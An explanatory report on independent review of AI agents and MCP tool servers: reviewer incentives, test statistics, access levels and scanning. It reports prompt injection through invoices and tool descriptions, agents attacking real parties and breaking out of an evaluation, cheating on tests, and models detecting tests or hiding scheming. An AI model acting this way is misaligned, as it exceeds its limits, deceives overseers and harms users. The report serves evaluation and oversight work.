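# Independent review of AI agents before deployment, and the incentives of the reviewers

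## What is reviewed, who reviews it, and when

An AI agent is a program that carries out a job in many steps, such as sorting a mailbox or paying bills. The person who relies on it can rarely check it alone. In an independent review, someone other than the maker examines the agent or the software it acts through. The reviewer may be a government institute that tests a new model for several weeks, a firm hired by the developer, or a program that scans an add-on before a public catalogue lists it.

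Published reviews of whole agents are still scarce. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, found agent-specific safety evaluations for only four of them, and no public information for 135 of its 240 safety-related entries. The survey counts what developers disclose, so some of the other 26 agents may have had undisclosed tests.

### The parts of an agent system

An agent system is a language model combined with instructions, a software loop, tools, permissions and safeguards, and it can take a series of actions without a person approving each one. The model only produces text. The instructions set its task and limits. The loop is ordinary software that sends the model the instructions and the conversation so far, finds any tool request in the model's output, runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. Permissions determine which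 accounts and files the tools may access and how much money they may move. Safeguards are checks on the system, such as a filter on incoming text or a confirmation prompt for a clerk.

Researchers often call every part of an agent except the model the "harness". *Boiling the Frog* (2026), an agent safety benchmark, makes the same distinction, in which the model reasons and the harness determines which actions are possible, what the model sees, and what persists from one step to the next.

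Take a procurement agent at a mid-sized company. It reads suppliers' invoices through one tool server and pays the suppliers through another.

### How a tool server works

A tool server is a program that offers an agent functions for reading or changing an outside system, such as a mailbox or a database. Many agents find and call these functions through an open standard, the Model Context Protocol (2026), or MCP. In July, its maintainers counted close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits. MCP connects a host, a client and a server. The host is the application that the customer runs, and it controls connections, consent and authorization, according to the MCP documentation. A client inside the host exchanges messages with the server, which a different company often runs.

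Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that governs functions, prescribes the exchange. For the procurement agent it goes like this:

1. The client asks the payment server for its list of tools.
2. The server returns, for each function, a name, a description in plain language and a formal statement of the inputs. Say there is one function, "pay_supplier", which takes an account number, an amount and a reference.
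3. The loop places these texts in front of the model.
4. The model, having read an invoice, writes a request to use "pay_supplier" with a certain account and amount, and the client sends the call.
5. The server makes the transfer and returns a line of text, perhaps "Payment of €4,200 accepted". The model reads that line and goes on from there.

Whoever runs the server writes text that the model reads in both the description and the result. Nothing in the exchange forces the model to treat that text as information rather than instructions.

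The Model Context Protocol allows a server's list of functions to change over time and to differ with the caller's credentials, so a reviewer with a test account could see different functions than the customer will. Servers can attach hints to a function, for example that it only reads data or that repeating a call does no harm, but clients must treat the hints as untrusted unless they trust the server. In a March post on these hints, the protocol's maintainers (Model Context Protocol, 2026) explained that an operator can label a function read-only even if it deletes files. They added that many servers ship without any hints. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a human be able to refuse a call.

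### What can go wrong, part by part

The model in the procurement agent may read a line in an invoice ("our bank details have changed, please use this account") and follow it. The instructions may contain no rule about changed bank details. The loop may resend a payment after a slow reply and pay the supplier twice. The permissions may allow payments of any size to any account, although the job only requires modest payments to known suppliers. The confirmation window may show the supplier's name and the amount but not the account number, so a clerk who clicks "yes" can approve a fraudulent payment even when every safeguard works as designed.

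Errors and leaks can also come from the servers. The invoice server may misread a digit or secretly copy every invoice to its operator. The payment server's description may contain an instruction for the model to put confidential details in the reference field.

Some faults appear only when tools are used together. The March post discusses a rule of thumb from Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, that data theft becomes possible once an agent combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. The procurement server that reads invoices and the one that pays bills might each look fine when reviewed separately. But once they are connected, anyone who can send the company an invoice can put text in front of a model that can move money. The maintainers conclude that risk depends on the session, meaning the particular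 mix of tools in use, and cannot be judged by reviewing one server alone.

### Why a review of the model is not enough

Developers and governments have focused much of their testing on models. This testing is useful, but there is now fairly direct evidence that its results do not carry over to agents built on those models.

*HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested language models in three harnesses on 128 simulated jobs. Each job was harmless, but the agent encountered a hostile instruction in a message, document or setting along the way. GLM-5.2 carried out the hostile instruction in 54.7% of runs in OpenClaw, 23.8% in Hermes and 12.6% in Nanobot. The ranking of models also changed between harnesses. MiniMax M3 carried out the instruction less often than GLM-5.2 in OpenClaw (31.2% against 54.7%) but more often in Nanobot (26.8% against 12.6%). A company that chose between these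 two models by testing them in one of those harnesses, then deployed its choice in the other, would have picked the more vulnerable model.

In the same experiment, GLM-5.2 in OpenClaw explicitly named a concrete security risk in 92.2% of runs. The attack succeeded in 54.7%, so both must have happened in at least 46.9% of runs (92.2 + 54.7 − 100). A reviewer who checked only whether the model recognises danger would therefore be reassured by an agent that fails about half the time. These percentages are useful for comparing set-ups, but they are a poor guide to how often agents would fail in real use, because every job contained an attack, the services were imitations, and another language model scored the runs.

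Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, reached a compatible result with a different method. They put the same harmful requests to four models alone and then to the same models inside five harnesses for scientific work. Some combinations complied far more often than the model alone, while others complied equally often or less. The researchers could not tell which element of the harness made the difference, so for now a reviewer has to test the assembled agent.

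Checking only the agent's final answer is not enough either. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety (2026)* points out that an agent can return a correct result but open files it had no right to access, or cause irreversible damage, along the way. The procurement agent might pay the right supplier the right amount but look through the payroll folder first, which only a record of its steps would show.

### Evaluation, audit, certification and listing

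People use these terms loosely, and confusing them leads to a lot of misplaced confidence. It helps to distinguish them by the question each is used to answer.

An evaluation measures how a system behaves, or what it can do, under stated conditions. For example, it might count how many of 500 test invoices with altered bank details a procurement agent pays.

An auditor checks whether a developer's claims are true and whether the product or the organisation meets a standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) describes an audit as a qualified party's systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. If the developer claims that no payment above €10,000 goes out without human approval, an auditor looks for the rule in the software, reads the logs and asks the staff about exceptions.

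In certification, a body vouches that a product meets a named standard. People who haven't seen the evidence rely on that yes-or-no verdict, so the tests behind it must be reliable. The British government's AI Security Institute, which took that name in February 2025, had earlier judged in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that the science was too young for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe.

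A registry is a public catalogue or marketplace of tool servers or agent add-ons, with or without review. A listing shows where to find a server and perhaps who published it. The official Model Context Protocol Registry checks that a publisher controls the account or web domain in the server's name. It leaves security scanning to the sites that host the code and the marketplaces that reuse its entries, although its maintainers can remove malicious servers manually. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, runs a separate Connectors Directory and does not ask for proof of domain ownership there. It tests the tools of "verified" entries for quality and compatibility, but warns in its documentation that "Verification isn't a security audit". A payment server could therefore be listed in both without anyone having checked its descriptions for hidden instructions.

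### Two ways for a review to be wrong

A false pass is a review that approves a product containing a fault the review was meant to find. If a reviewer clears the procurement agent and it later follows instructions in an invoice to pay a fraudster, the review was a false pass, provided it covered such attacks. A false alarm is a review that reports a fault where there is none. Flagging the payment server merely because it sends bank details out of the company would be a false alarm, since any payment requires this.

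Under this proviso, a directory that tests only for compatibility does not give a false pass when it lists a server that steals from users, but a user who took the tick next to the server's name as a promise of safety is harmed all the same.

The effect of the two errors also depends on how common faults are. In an invented example, a registry receives 1,000 servers, 40 of them faulty. The review misses a quarter of the faulty servers and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. It therefore approves 10 faulty servers and flags 78, of which 48 are sound. Makers will complain about the 48 straight away, but nobody will notice the 10 until someone loses money. This difference alone gives a registry operator some reason to be lenient.

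### The three moments of review

Pre-deployment review can take place at three moments, and an approval at one of them says little about the next.

The earliest point for review is before the developer uses the agent internally. Staff may work with an agent for months before any customer does, and Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover internal use because a system can cause harm even if it never reaches the public. The developer of the procurement agent, for example, might well use it in its own accounts department first.

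The second is before public release, which is what most people mean by pre-deployment testing.

The third comes before a tool server enters a registry or before an organisation connects it. These two decisions differ because only the organisation can know which other servers it will combine with the one under review. Dartmouth, the American college, reviews each third-party connector for security risk and fit with its policies before members may use it with Claude, and reviews it again if its scope changes.

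Approvals go out of date quickly. The AI Security Institute lists connecting new tools to a model as a reason to test again, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion may mislead within days or weeks. The problem is worse for tool servers because, as Anthropic notes, the developer of a verified connector continues to operate it and control its tools. Anthropic's directory policy (2026) accordingly refers to both initial and ongoing reviews.

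### The kinds of reviewer

A reviewer is any person, organisation or program that assesses an agent system or tool server it did not build. This includes another team at the same developer, though such a team has little independence. Contracted firms review for a fee, and non-profits do similar work, often funded by donations. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside the developer for a period, with access to internal systems and staff. Government institutes test on behalf of the state, registry operators decide what to list in their catalogues, certification bodies certify against a standard, and insurers examine a risk before they cover it.

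The table gives the usual arrangement for each. "Publication" means publication of the findings.

| Reviewer | Who chooses it | Who pays | Who can stop publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's other team | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Contracted firm | The developer | The developer | Usually the developer, through the contract |
| Non-profit | Itself, for tests of a public product; the developer, for inside access | Donors, sometimes the developer | Nobody, for public tests; often the developer, for confidential material |
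| Embedded evaluator | The developer, with the evaluator's employer | The employer or the developer | The developer, unless the contract reserves a right to publish |
| Government institute | The state, but the developer must agree where no law compels access | Taxpayers | The government, and the developer where an agreement allows it |
| Registry operator | The maker, by submitting to that registry | The operator, or the maker where there is a fee | The operator |
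| Certification body | The maker | The maker | The maker can often keep a refusal quiet |
| Insurer | The applicant for cover | The policyholder, through the premium | The insurer and the applicant |

Individual contracts depart from this, and outsiders mostly cannot see by how much. Brundage and colleagues report that when developers grant access to non-public information, they typically use custom contracts whose terms rarely become public, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. Registry operators are more open about money. Anthropic states that inclusion in its directory is free and that every submission goes through one review process. This removes fees as a source of pressure, but the company is still reviewing add-ons that make its own product more attractive.

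### What independence does and does not supply

The case for outside review starts with the developer's interest in a favourable result, which lets it release on time, win customers and keep pace with rivals. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports that Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the non-profit Humane Intelligence, told a 2024 workshop that in standard practice "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Brundage and colleagues add that deadlines put pressure on internal safety teams to narrow a review or sign off early, and that close-knit teams stop voicing doubts even without such pressure. Several contributors to their paper work for organisations that carry out outside assessments, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have a stake in more assessments being done. However, the conflict of interest they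 describe can be established without relying on their word, because the developer gains from a pass.

An independent reviewer may still lack the skills the review requires. At the same workshop, Lama Ahmad of OpenAI complained of a lack of clear frameworks for deciding which outside evaluators to trust, and in which areas. An accounting firm with no ties to the procurement agent's developer may know invoice fraud well but not know that a tool description can carry instructions to a model.

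A reviewer's access can range from sending queries to the finished product to inspecting the model's internals, the training records and the staff's messages. The developer usually decides how much of that an outsider gets. Brundage and colleagues point out that a company's own statements draw on inside knowledge but lack credibility, while outsiders who have credibility often cannot see enough to judge the risk. For example, a reviewer who can only feed invoices to a procurement agent and watch the payments will not learn that the developer switched off the approval rule for its largest customer.

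## How outsiders test an agent, and what the results can show

Suppose the developer of the procurement agent hires a small testing firm a month before release. The developer will ask for something like "check that it's safe to let this pay our customers' bills", which nobody can run as a test. Much of the skill in a review is turning such a request into tasks that someone can run, count and repeat.

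### A review of the procurement agent, step by step

The firm begins with an inventory of tools and permissions. For each function the agent can call, the firm records what it reads, what it changes and what limits apply. This can reveal faults before any tests run. The firm might learn that the payment function has no upper limit, or that the invoice function opens the whole mailbox, including payroll letters. Scans of the individual tool servers can fill in part of the inventory, but they don't cover combinations of tools.

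The reviewer then specifies the claims to be tested. *Best Practice*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, tells evaluators to define what they are measuring, and what they are leaving out, before they run any tests. For example, "The agent never pays an account that differs from the supplier file unless a clerk has confirmed the new number" is specific enough because a single payment can refute it, while "The agent is good at spotting fraud" is too vague. The guide covers automated tests of models and leaves agents to other documents, though the Network thinks many of its practices also apply to agents.

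The claims also depend on which service the developer buys. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, distinguishes three. In confirmation, outsiders check or rerun the developer's own tests. In robustness work, they use their own methods, including attacks. In supplementation, they provide expertise that the developer lacks. Even flawless confirmation work on the procurement agent could miss altered bank details if the developer never thought to test for them.

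The firm also needs access to the version that will ship, with the same instructions and tool settings, and ideally to a second copy with the safeguards switched off. Without the second copy, the firm may be unable to tell whether the agent declined to pay a fraudster or tried to pay and was blocked by a filter, which is much less reassuring.

The firm then builds a test environment with an imitation bank, a supplier file and a mailbox full of messages from invented companies. The environment has to resemble real work and be closed off from outside systems, and these aims conflict. In a 2026 test by the AI Security Institute (AISI), agents had to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a hidden string of characters. According to OpenAI, the instructions named several systems as out of scope, but AISI left the agents connected to the live internet so that they could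 download tools and work much as human attackers do. In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A procurement test with a working email account carries a similar risk, because the agent may email real suppliers.

The firm then runs ordinary and hostile tasks. The ordinary ones include duplicate invoices, credit notes, foreign currencies and a supplier that really has changed its bank, because an agent that refuses every change of account would pass all the fraud tests and still be useless. Hostile tasks add an opponent, such as a sender of forged invoices. The firm repeats each task, since the same model can act differently on the same input. It also has to allow long runs. AISI found that raising the cap on how much computing an agent may use changes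 the capability evaluators measure. An agent cut off after 20 steps may look incapable of something it would do at step 200.

Reviewers then read the records of the agent's actions. AISI staff read transcripts themselves for every capability evaluation the institute publishes. A large review produces more pages than people can read, so AI programs increasingly do part of the reading. The Network wants evaluators to check any automated scoring against human judgement on a representative sample.

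Scoring rules need to be set before the test. If the claims about the agent covered privacy, for example, a run in which it opens the payroll folder and then pays the right supplier should count as a failure. The report then gives the version tested, the settings and the number of runs. It also lists what the firm had no time to test, although customers are least likely to read that part.

### The arithmetic of a clean result

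Suppose the firm gives the agent 100 ordinary invoices, drawn at random from the kind its customers receive, and the agent makes no wrong payment. Let *p* be the agent's true failure rate, the share of such invoices it would get wrong in the long run. If the runs are independent, the chance of no errors in 100 invoices is (1 − *p*)^100. An agent with a 1% failure rate would therefore have a 37% chance of getting all 100 right.

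If an agent completes 100 test runs without a failure, the usual convention is to calculate the upper limit on its failure rate, *p*, at 95% confidence. This is the rate at which the agent would have a 1-in-20 chance of passing all 100 runs. Solving (1 − *p*)^100 = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or 2.95%. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same figure. For an agent that pays 10,000 invoices a day, a 2.95% failure rate means 295 wrong payments daily.

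| Clean runs | Failure rate could be as high as | Wrong payments a day at 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 295 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 30 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

These are ceilings. The real number may be zero, and 100 clean runs give no way of telling the two situations apart.

The ceilings on the failure rate are also too low if the runs are too alike or the scorer misses failures. If the firm wrote ten invoices and ran each in ten slight variations, its 100 runs may carry hardly more information than ten, and the ceiling for ten runs without a failure is 26%. If the scorer overlooks one failure in five, the ceiling for 100 runs with no recorded failures rises from 2.95% to 3.7%.

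More test runs cannot fully show how often an agent will fail against hostile users, because fraudsters look for its weak spots, while ordinary invoices hit them only by chance. If a forged invoice gets past the agent only 1% of the time, someone who sends 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one payment, and 300 attempts raise that to 95%. Sending that many invoices costs almost nothing. A fraudster who finds wording that works can also send it to every customer of the same agent, so the past failure rate is a poor guide to the current one.

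The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that the results of adversarial testing depend heavily on the testers' skill and creativity, and that attackers may find the most dangerous methods only after release. So when an agent passes such a test, the result shows only that these testers, with this budget, did not find a successful attack. A failure is much easier to interpret, because a single payment to a forged account proves that the agent can be fooled, however many tests were run.

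### Two tests of GPT-6 Astra that point in opposite directions

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, AISI tested whether the model would carry out attacks that nobody had asked for. AISI ran the test in a simulation, with the filters against misuse of the model's hacking skills switched off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack, meaning it tampered with software that others would later install, in 29.2% of runs. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3% of runs, and the older GPT-5.5 in none. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed such attacks.

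The test's design makes Astra harder to compare with the two older models. Astra often asked for permission first, which they never did, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval. A firmer reply might have lowered Astra's figure, though in some runs Astra noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

In its launch post, OpenAI reported its own test, similar to AISI's, of whether a model goes beyond its intended scope when a task is difficult or impossible. Sol, tested without the released product's safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and Astra did so in 0%. Astra therefore looks far better behaved than Sol on OpenAI's test but far worse on AISI's.

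Both results can be true because they come from different situations. A company that chose between the two models using only one result would have been misled about the other situation. OpenAI designed its test around the July 2026 incident in which its agents broke out of an internal evaluation and into the software platform Hugging Face. A developer has good reason to fix the behaviour that caused such an incident, but the fix may not extend to similar behaviours. Socket, a software security company, complained that the launch post left out the independent findings, although the accompanying system card described them. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

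AISI concludes that past incidents are a valuable source of tests, but that spotting failures with no precedent remains an open problem. The firm should therefore test the procurement agent on last year's invoice frauds, but passing those tests would be limited evidence that the agent can resist new kinds of fraud.

A later AISI test measured ability, not propensity. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with hardened defences and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra took control in 12 of 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. A dozen runs are enough to show a high success rate when an agent nearly always succeeds. Twelve successes in 12 independent runs put the true rate at 78% or more, with 95% confidence.

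However, that figure applies only to the test's conditions, which favoured the attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the main ones: no security team was watching the network, one standard Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and a configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

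Zero Energy also suggests why agent tests have so few runs. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and $429 for each success. At that price, 100 runs would cost about $43,000, and the 30,000 runs in the last row of the table would cost almost $13 million. Testing an agent on invoices costs far less, but the rare and elaborate failures that worry people most tend to need long runs.

### When an agent cheats on the test

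In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In these tasks, a model must find a hidden string by hacking within a defined scope and set of rules, and it cheats if it reaches the string by going outside them. AISI said that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating had inflated its published results. It could hardly give a stronger assurance, because undetected cheating looks the same as a legitimate solution.

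A reviewer who finds that an agent cheated on some tasks must still decide how to score them. In a hypothetical example, an agent solves 40 of 100 tasks honestly, passes 20 by cheating and fails 40. Its score is 60% if the reviewer counts cheating as success, 40% if cheating counts as failure, and 50% (40 of 80) if those 20 tasks are excluded. Which score to use depends on the purpose. A customer who wants to know how often the agent does the job as intended needs the 40%. Someone worried about what the agent might manage by any means should look at the 60%. A careful reviewer publishes all three scores, along with the transcripts of the 20 tasks where the agent cheated.

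In a safety review, an agent's cheating may be the most useful thing anyone finds. Suppose the procurement agent has to make the month's payments match the supplier file, and does so by editing the file. The totals would agree, but no sensible reviewer would count the task as completed.

### Levels of access and what each lets a reviewer find

Until recently there was no common vocabulary for describing a reviewer's access. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose three levels, which combine access to the model, information about it, and time. With black-box access, the reviewer sends inputs and sees outputs. Grey-box access opens some of the model's internals, and white-box access opens all of them. Each level includes the ones before it.

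| Level | What the reviewer may do with the model | What the developer discloses | What the reviewer can find |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black box | Query it, also without its safety training or filters; read its written reasoning | Its standing instructions, its tools and permissions, an outline of safeguards and training topics | Mostly obvious weaknesses |
| AL2, grey box | Train it further on the reviewer's own data; see the probability of each possible next word; see how filters respond | Tool configurations, settings used in operation, methods behind internal tests | Abilities that ordinary prompting leaves dormant; more exact rates; weak points in filters |
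| AL3, white box | Inspect and alter its internal states; examine the filters directly | Design of the software around the model, full internal test reports, make-up of the training data | Hidden triggers and deliberate underperformance that querying may miss |

Charnock and colleagues set the review time at 20 business days or more for the first two levels of access and longer for the third. They doubt that one kind of access can replace another. For example, a reviewer with all the training data would still struggle to find a hidden trigger through queries alone.

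The scheme was designed for tests of dangerous abilities in models, and its order looks odd for agents. The design of the loop around the model, including how it filters outside information, comes only at the third level. Yet experiments by Bai and colleagues showed that the loop's software strongly affects how often an agent carries out hostile instructions. A firm reviewing the procurement agent would want the loop's design from the start and could probably do without the model's internal states.

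Evaluators often get less than even the first level of access. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for at least 20 business days for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues note that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risks, agreed with OpenAI on five business days for Astra and narrowed its plans to fit, but got four. Charnock and colleagues judge that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or rerun failed ones.

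Developers have reasons to limit reviewers' access. A reviewer who can train the model further or study its filters learns how to defeat its safeguards, and a leak of the reviewer's notes would help attackers. The probabilities the model assigns to possible next words can reveal its size and design. A reviewer who works for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Supervising outsiders takes staff time. A long review can delay a release, and the model may change so much during the review that the reviewers have tested the wrong version. The Frontier Model Forum therefore wants reviewers to receive only the information they need.

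Charnock and colleagues answer that most of this is manageable. Developers can keep the model on their own servers, give reviewers access through a controlled interface or on site, log what the reviewers do, and bind them by contract. Charnock and colleagues consider the second level of access feasible today. When they wrote, no outside evaluator had piloted the third level on a closed model, so claims about how well white-box methods work are based on openly available models.

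Security is a serious reason to restrict access to an agent's internal states and training data, but it does little to justify withholding a list of the agent's tools. It also doesn't explain a four-day testing window, which has to do with release dates.

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that evaluators also need to keep their test sets private. If the testing firm runs its forged invoices on the developer's servers, the developer could keep copies and train the next version on them. The agent would then score better without necessarily being harder to deceive.

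Documents alone may not help much either. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors primarily need access to people. For the procurement agent, one frank conversation with the engineer who wrote the approval rule might be more useful than the whole code archive.

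### The case against testing only the finished version

The discussion so far concerns products that are finished or nearly finished. *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that this is too late for one kind of fault, called scheming. An AI schemes when it covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend and hides its intentions or abilities from them.

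According to this argument, a scheming model can escape detection in its final version only if two conditions are both met. It must never misbehave visibly while people have effective oversight, and its reasoning must be so hard to follow that nobody can work out how it would have acted in other circumstances. Under the same argument, one of these conditions may not yet be met during training. A tendency to game the training process might show openly in a version saved halfway through, and later training might then hide it.

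Apollo Research therefore proposes that outsiders examine the training itself. At the shallowest level, they would test saved intermediate versions of the model. At a deeper level, they would inspect the data and reward signals and review the developer's decisions when something went wrong. For example, a developer might notice alarming passages in a model's written reasoning and respond by training it on examples of nicer-looking reasoning. Doing this once may be sensible, but doing it repeatedly comes close to training the model to hide what it is doing. A reviewer with access to only the final version would then see just the nicer-looking reasoning.

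The proposal has weak points, and Apollo Research admits several of them. It thinks scheming is likely easier to detect during training, but is very uncertain about this. Nobody has seen a coherent schemer in the wild, so nobody knows what the right test would be, even with perfect access. The developer's staff also know the training far better than an outsider could, and the data are among the industry's most valuable secrets. Apollo Research, which intends to offer such assessments, suggests starting small, with fixed tests that the developer runs on its own intermediate versions, or with an older training run whose secrets matter less. This work could run alongside training, so it need not delay a release.

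Testing intermediate versions seems worth trying on these terms, since it is cheap and exposes little. The case for giving reviewers access to training data is weaker until the cheaper tests have found a problem. The proposal also does not address the many agents whose developers rent a model from another company. If the procurement agent's developer does this, it has no training records to show, and the reviewer would need the cooperation of the model's owner, which is not a party to the review.

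Final testing also comes too late to cover the developer's own use of the agent. In 2024, AISI suggested testing at intervals, including when a model in training first outperforms the best previous one.

### When the agent recognises the test

A test predicts later behaviour only if the agent behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes how models increasingly detect when they are being tested. Some then change their behaviour, and may underperform on tests of dangerous abilities or act more cooperatively than they otherwise would. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) gives an early example in which Claude 3.7 recognised a test and decided against misbehaving.

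There is evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reported that covert harmful behaviour rose when researchers removed a model's awareness of being evaluated and fell when they added it. Recognition therefore makes test results look too good. Hobbhahn put awareness at 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for experimental models. The trade news site Forkast cites an Apollo Research figure of 41.1% of samples for GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. These figures may come from different tests, so they don't reliably show how fast awareness is growing, but the latest is high enough to matter on its own.

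Suppose the procurement agent passes 100 tests but recognises 41 of them as tests. If those 41 runs are no evidence of how it behaves in real use, 59 clean runs remain, and the upper limit on the failure rate, calculated as before, rises from about 3% to about 5%. That would be tolerable. But reviewers count only the recognition they can see, usually in the model's written reasoning. If the agent recognised all 100 tests without writing it down, none of the runs would be informative.

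A model's written reasoning is becoming a worse guide to whether it has recognised who it is talking to. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, gave models the same tasks while varying who they seemed to be talking to. Answers tended to be more cautious with apparent employees of AI laboratories, though the effects were small on average. Older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that this is no longer visible in newer models.

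It is hard to hide a test from the agent being tested. In 2026 AISI put the open-source agent OpenClaw into a closed test environment and took precautions to keep it from learning where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and worked out a timeline of some of the institute's research. The procurement firm's imitation mailbox, with its invented suppliers and no messages older than last month, would be easier to recognize as a test. AISI names recognition of the simulation as the main limitation of its supply-chain results for Astra.

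In May, Apollo Research (2026) concluded that external evaluators need white-box access so that they can look inside the model for signs that it recognizes a test, instead of relying on its output to reveal this. Apollo had made a broader case for white-box access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), when test recognition was a less pressing problem.

Researchers disagree about how far all this discredits existing tests. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in situations where they believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, agrees that results are hard to generalize beyond the settings tested. But he told NPR that there is "pretty strong evidence" that current systems are not gaming their tasks to pursue some long-term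 goal. If he is right, agents that behave better under observation make tests less reliable, but they are not yet scheming toward such a goal.

Chiodo would sample what a model does when it has no indication that it is being observed. For the procurement agent, that would mean checking randomly chosen payments from live use, which avoids the problem of the unconvincing mailbox. Steinhardt objects that sampling does not let anyone anticipate new problems, and in this example the customer would already have paid the forged invoice by the time it appeared in the sample.

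## How tool servers are vetted, and how often vetting fails

The procurement agent's payment server is ordinary software, so a reviewer can read its code and run it in a closed environment. That should make it easier to check than the agent, but there are too many servers for people to review each one this way. An, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected listings from ten public sources for *Rethinking MCP Security*, a study led from Fudan University, and found 64,611 distinct server projects. Most vetting therefore consists of quick automated checks, and people look mainly at what the checks flag.

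### What each check can and cannot see

The simplest check establishes who is publishing the server. For packages on npm, a large public host of JavaScript software, Model Context Protocol requires the server's name in the listing to match a name written inside the package, so a stranger cannot list someone else's package as their own. This check does not catch look-alike names. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) gives the example of a server called "github-mcp" instead of "github". A fraudster who registers a name one word away from the payment server's can pass the identity check too. A publisher with a proven identity can also still write careless code.

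Reviewers can check a server much more thoroughly by reading its source code, or having a program read it, to find places where outside input reaches a dangerous operation, such as a database query or a system command. This can uncover faults that the server's documentation does not mention. However, An and colleagues found that code-reading programs also report routes an attacker could never use once the server is running. The published code may also differ from the software in use. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a study of servers on the open internet, attributes these differences to different versions, added wrappers and the operator's own settings. If the payment server runs on the operator's machines, there may be no published code at all.

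Dependency checks cover the third-party packages a server uses. A scanner compares them with lists of known bad versions, or looks for names suspiciously close to those of popular packages. It cannot recognise a harmful package that nobody has reported yet.

Another kind of scanner requests the server's list of functions and checks their descriptions for instructions aimed at the model. This is fast and works on remote servers. It also covers text that people tend to miss. Song, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond the Protocol* that the model receives the full description while the user may see only a simplified one. But a description is only the maker's account of what the function does. An and colleagues describe a shop server that passed unsafe outside text to the model. Scanners that read the source code found the problem, but those that read only the description missed it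 because the description looked harmless.

A reviewer can also run the server in isolation, call its functions and watch what it does, but first has to get it started. An and colleagues built an automated system that started 37,288 of the 64,611 projects, or 58%. Missing outside dependencies, such as account credentials, caused 64% of the failures. A reviewer of the payment server would need a bank account or a convincing imitation of one. Even then, the reviewer would miss misbehavior that occurs only on payments above €50,000 unless they tested a payment that large.

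Some tools combine reading a server's code with running it. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) first traces how outside input moves through the code, then tries to exploit what it finds. On a random sample of 500 servers, the process averaged about 15 minutes per server, of which reading the code took 83 seconds.

Manual review is the only check in which someone can ask whether a function makes sense for a server's purpose, but its results depend heavily on the reviewer. Song and colleagues told 20 volunteers that four of the 13 servers in a catalogue were malicious and asked them to find those four. The volunteers made 23 correct identifications out of a possible 80, and only one person found all four. The six participants with a security role found 13 of a possible 24, while the other 14 found 10 of a possible 56.

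### What the catalogues promise

Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* tells users of the official registry to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". The maintainers remove illegal content, malware, spam and servers that do not work, but they do not remove buggy servers or servers with security vulnerabilities. A payment server that lets any caller pay anyone could therefore stay in the registry if the flaw was an honest mistake.

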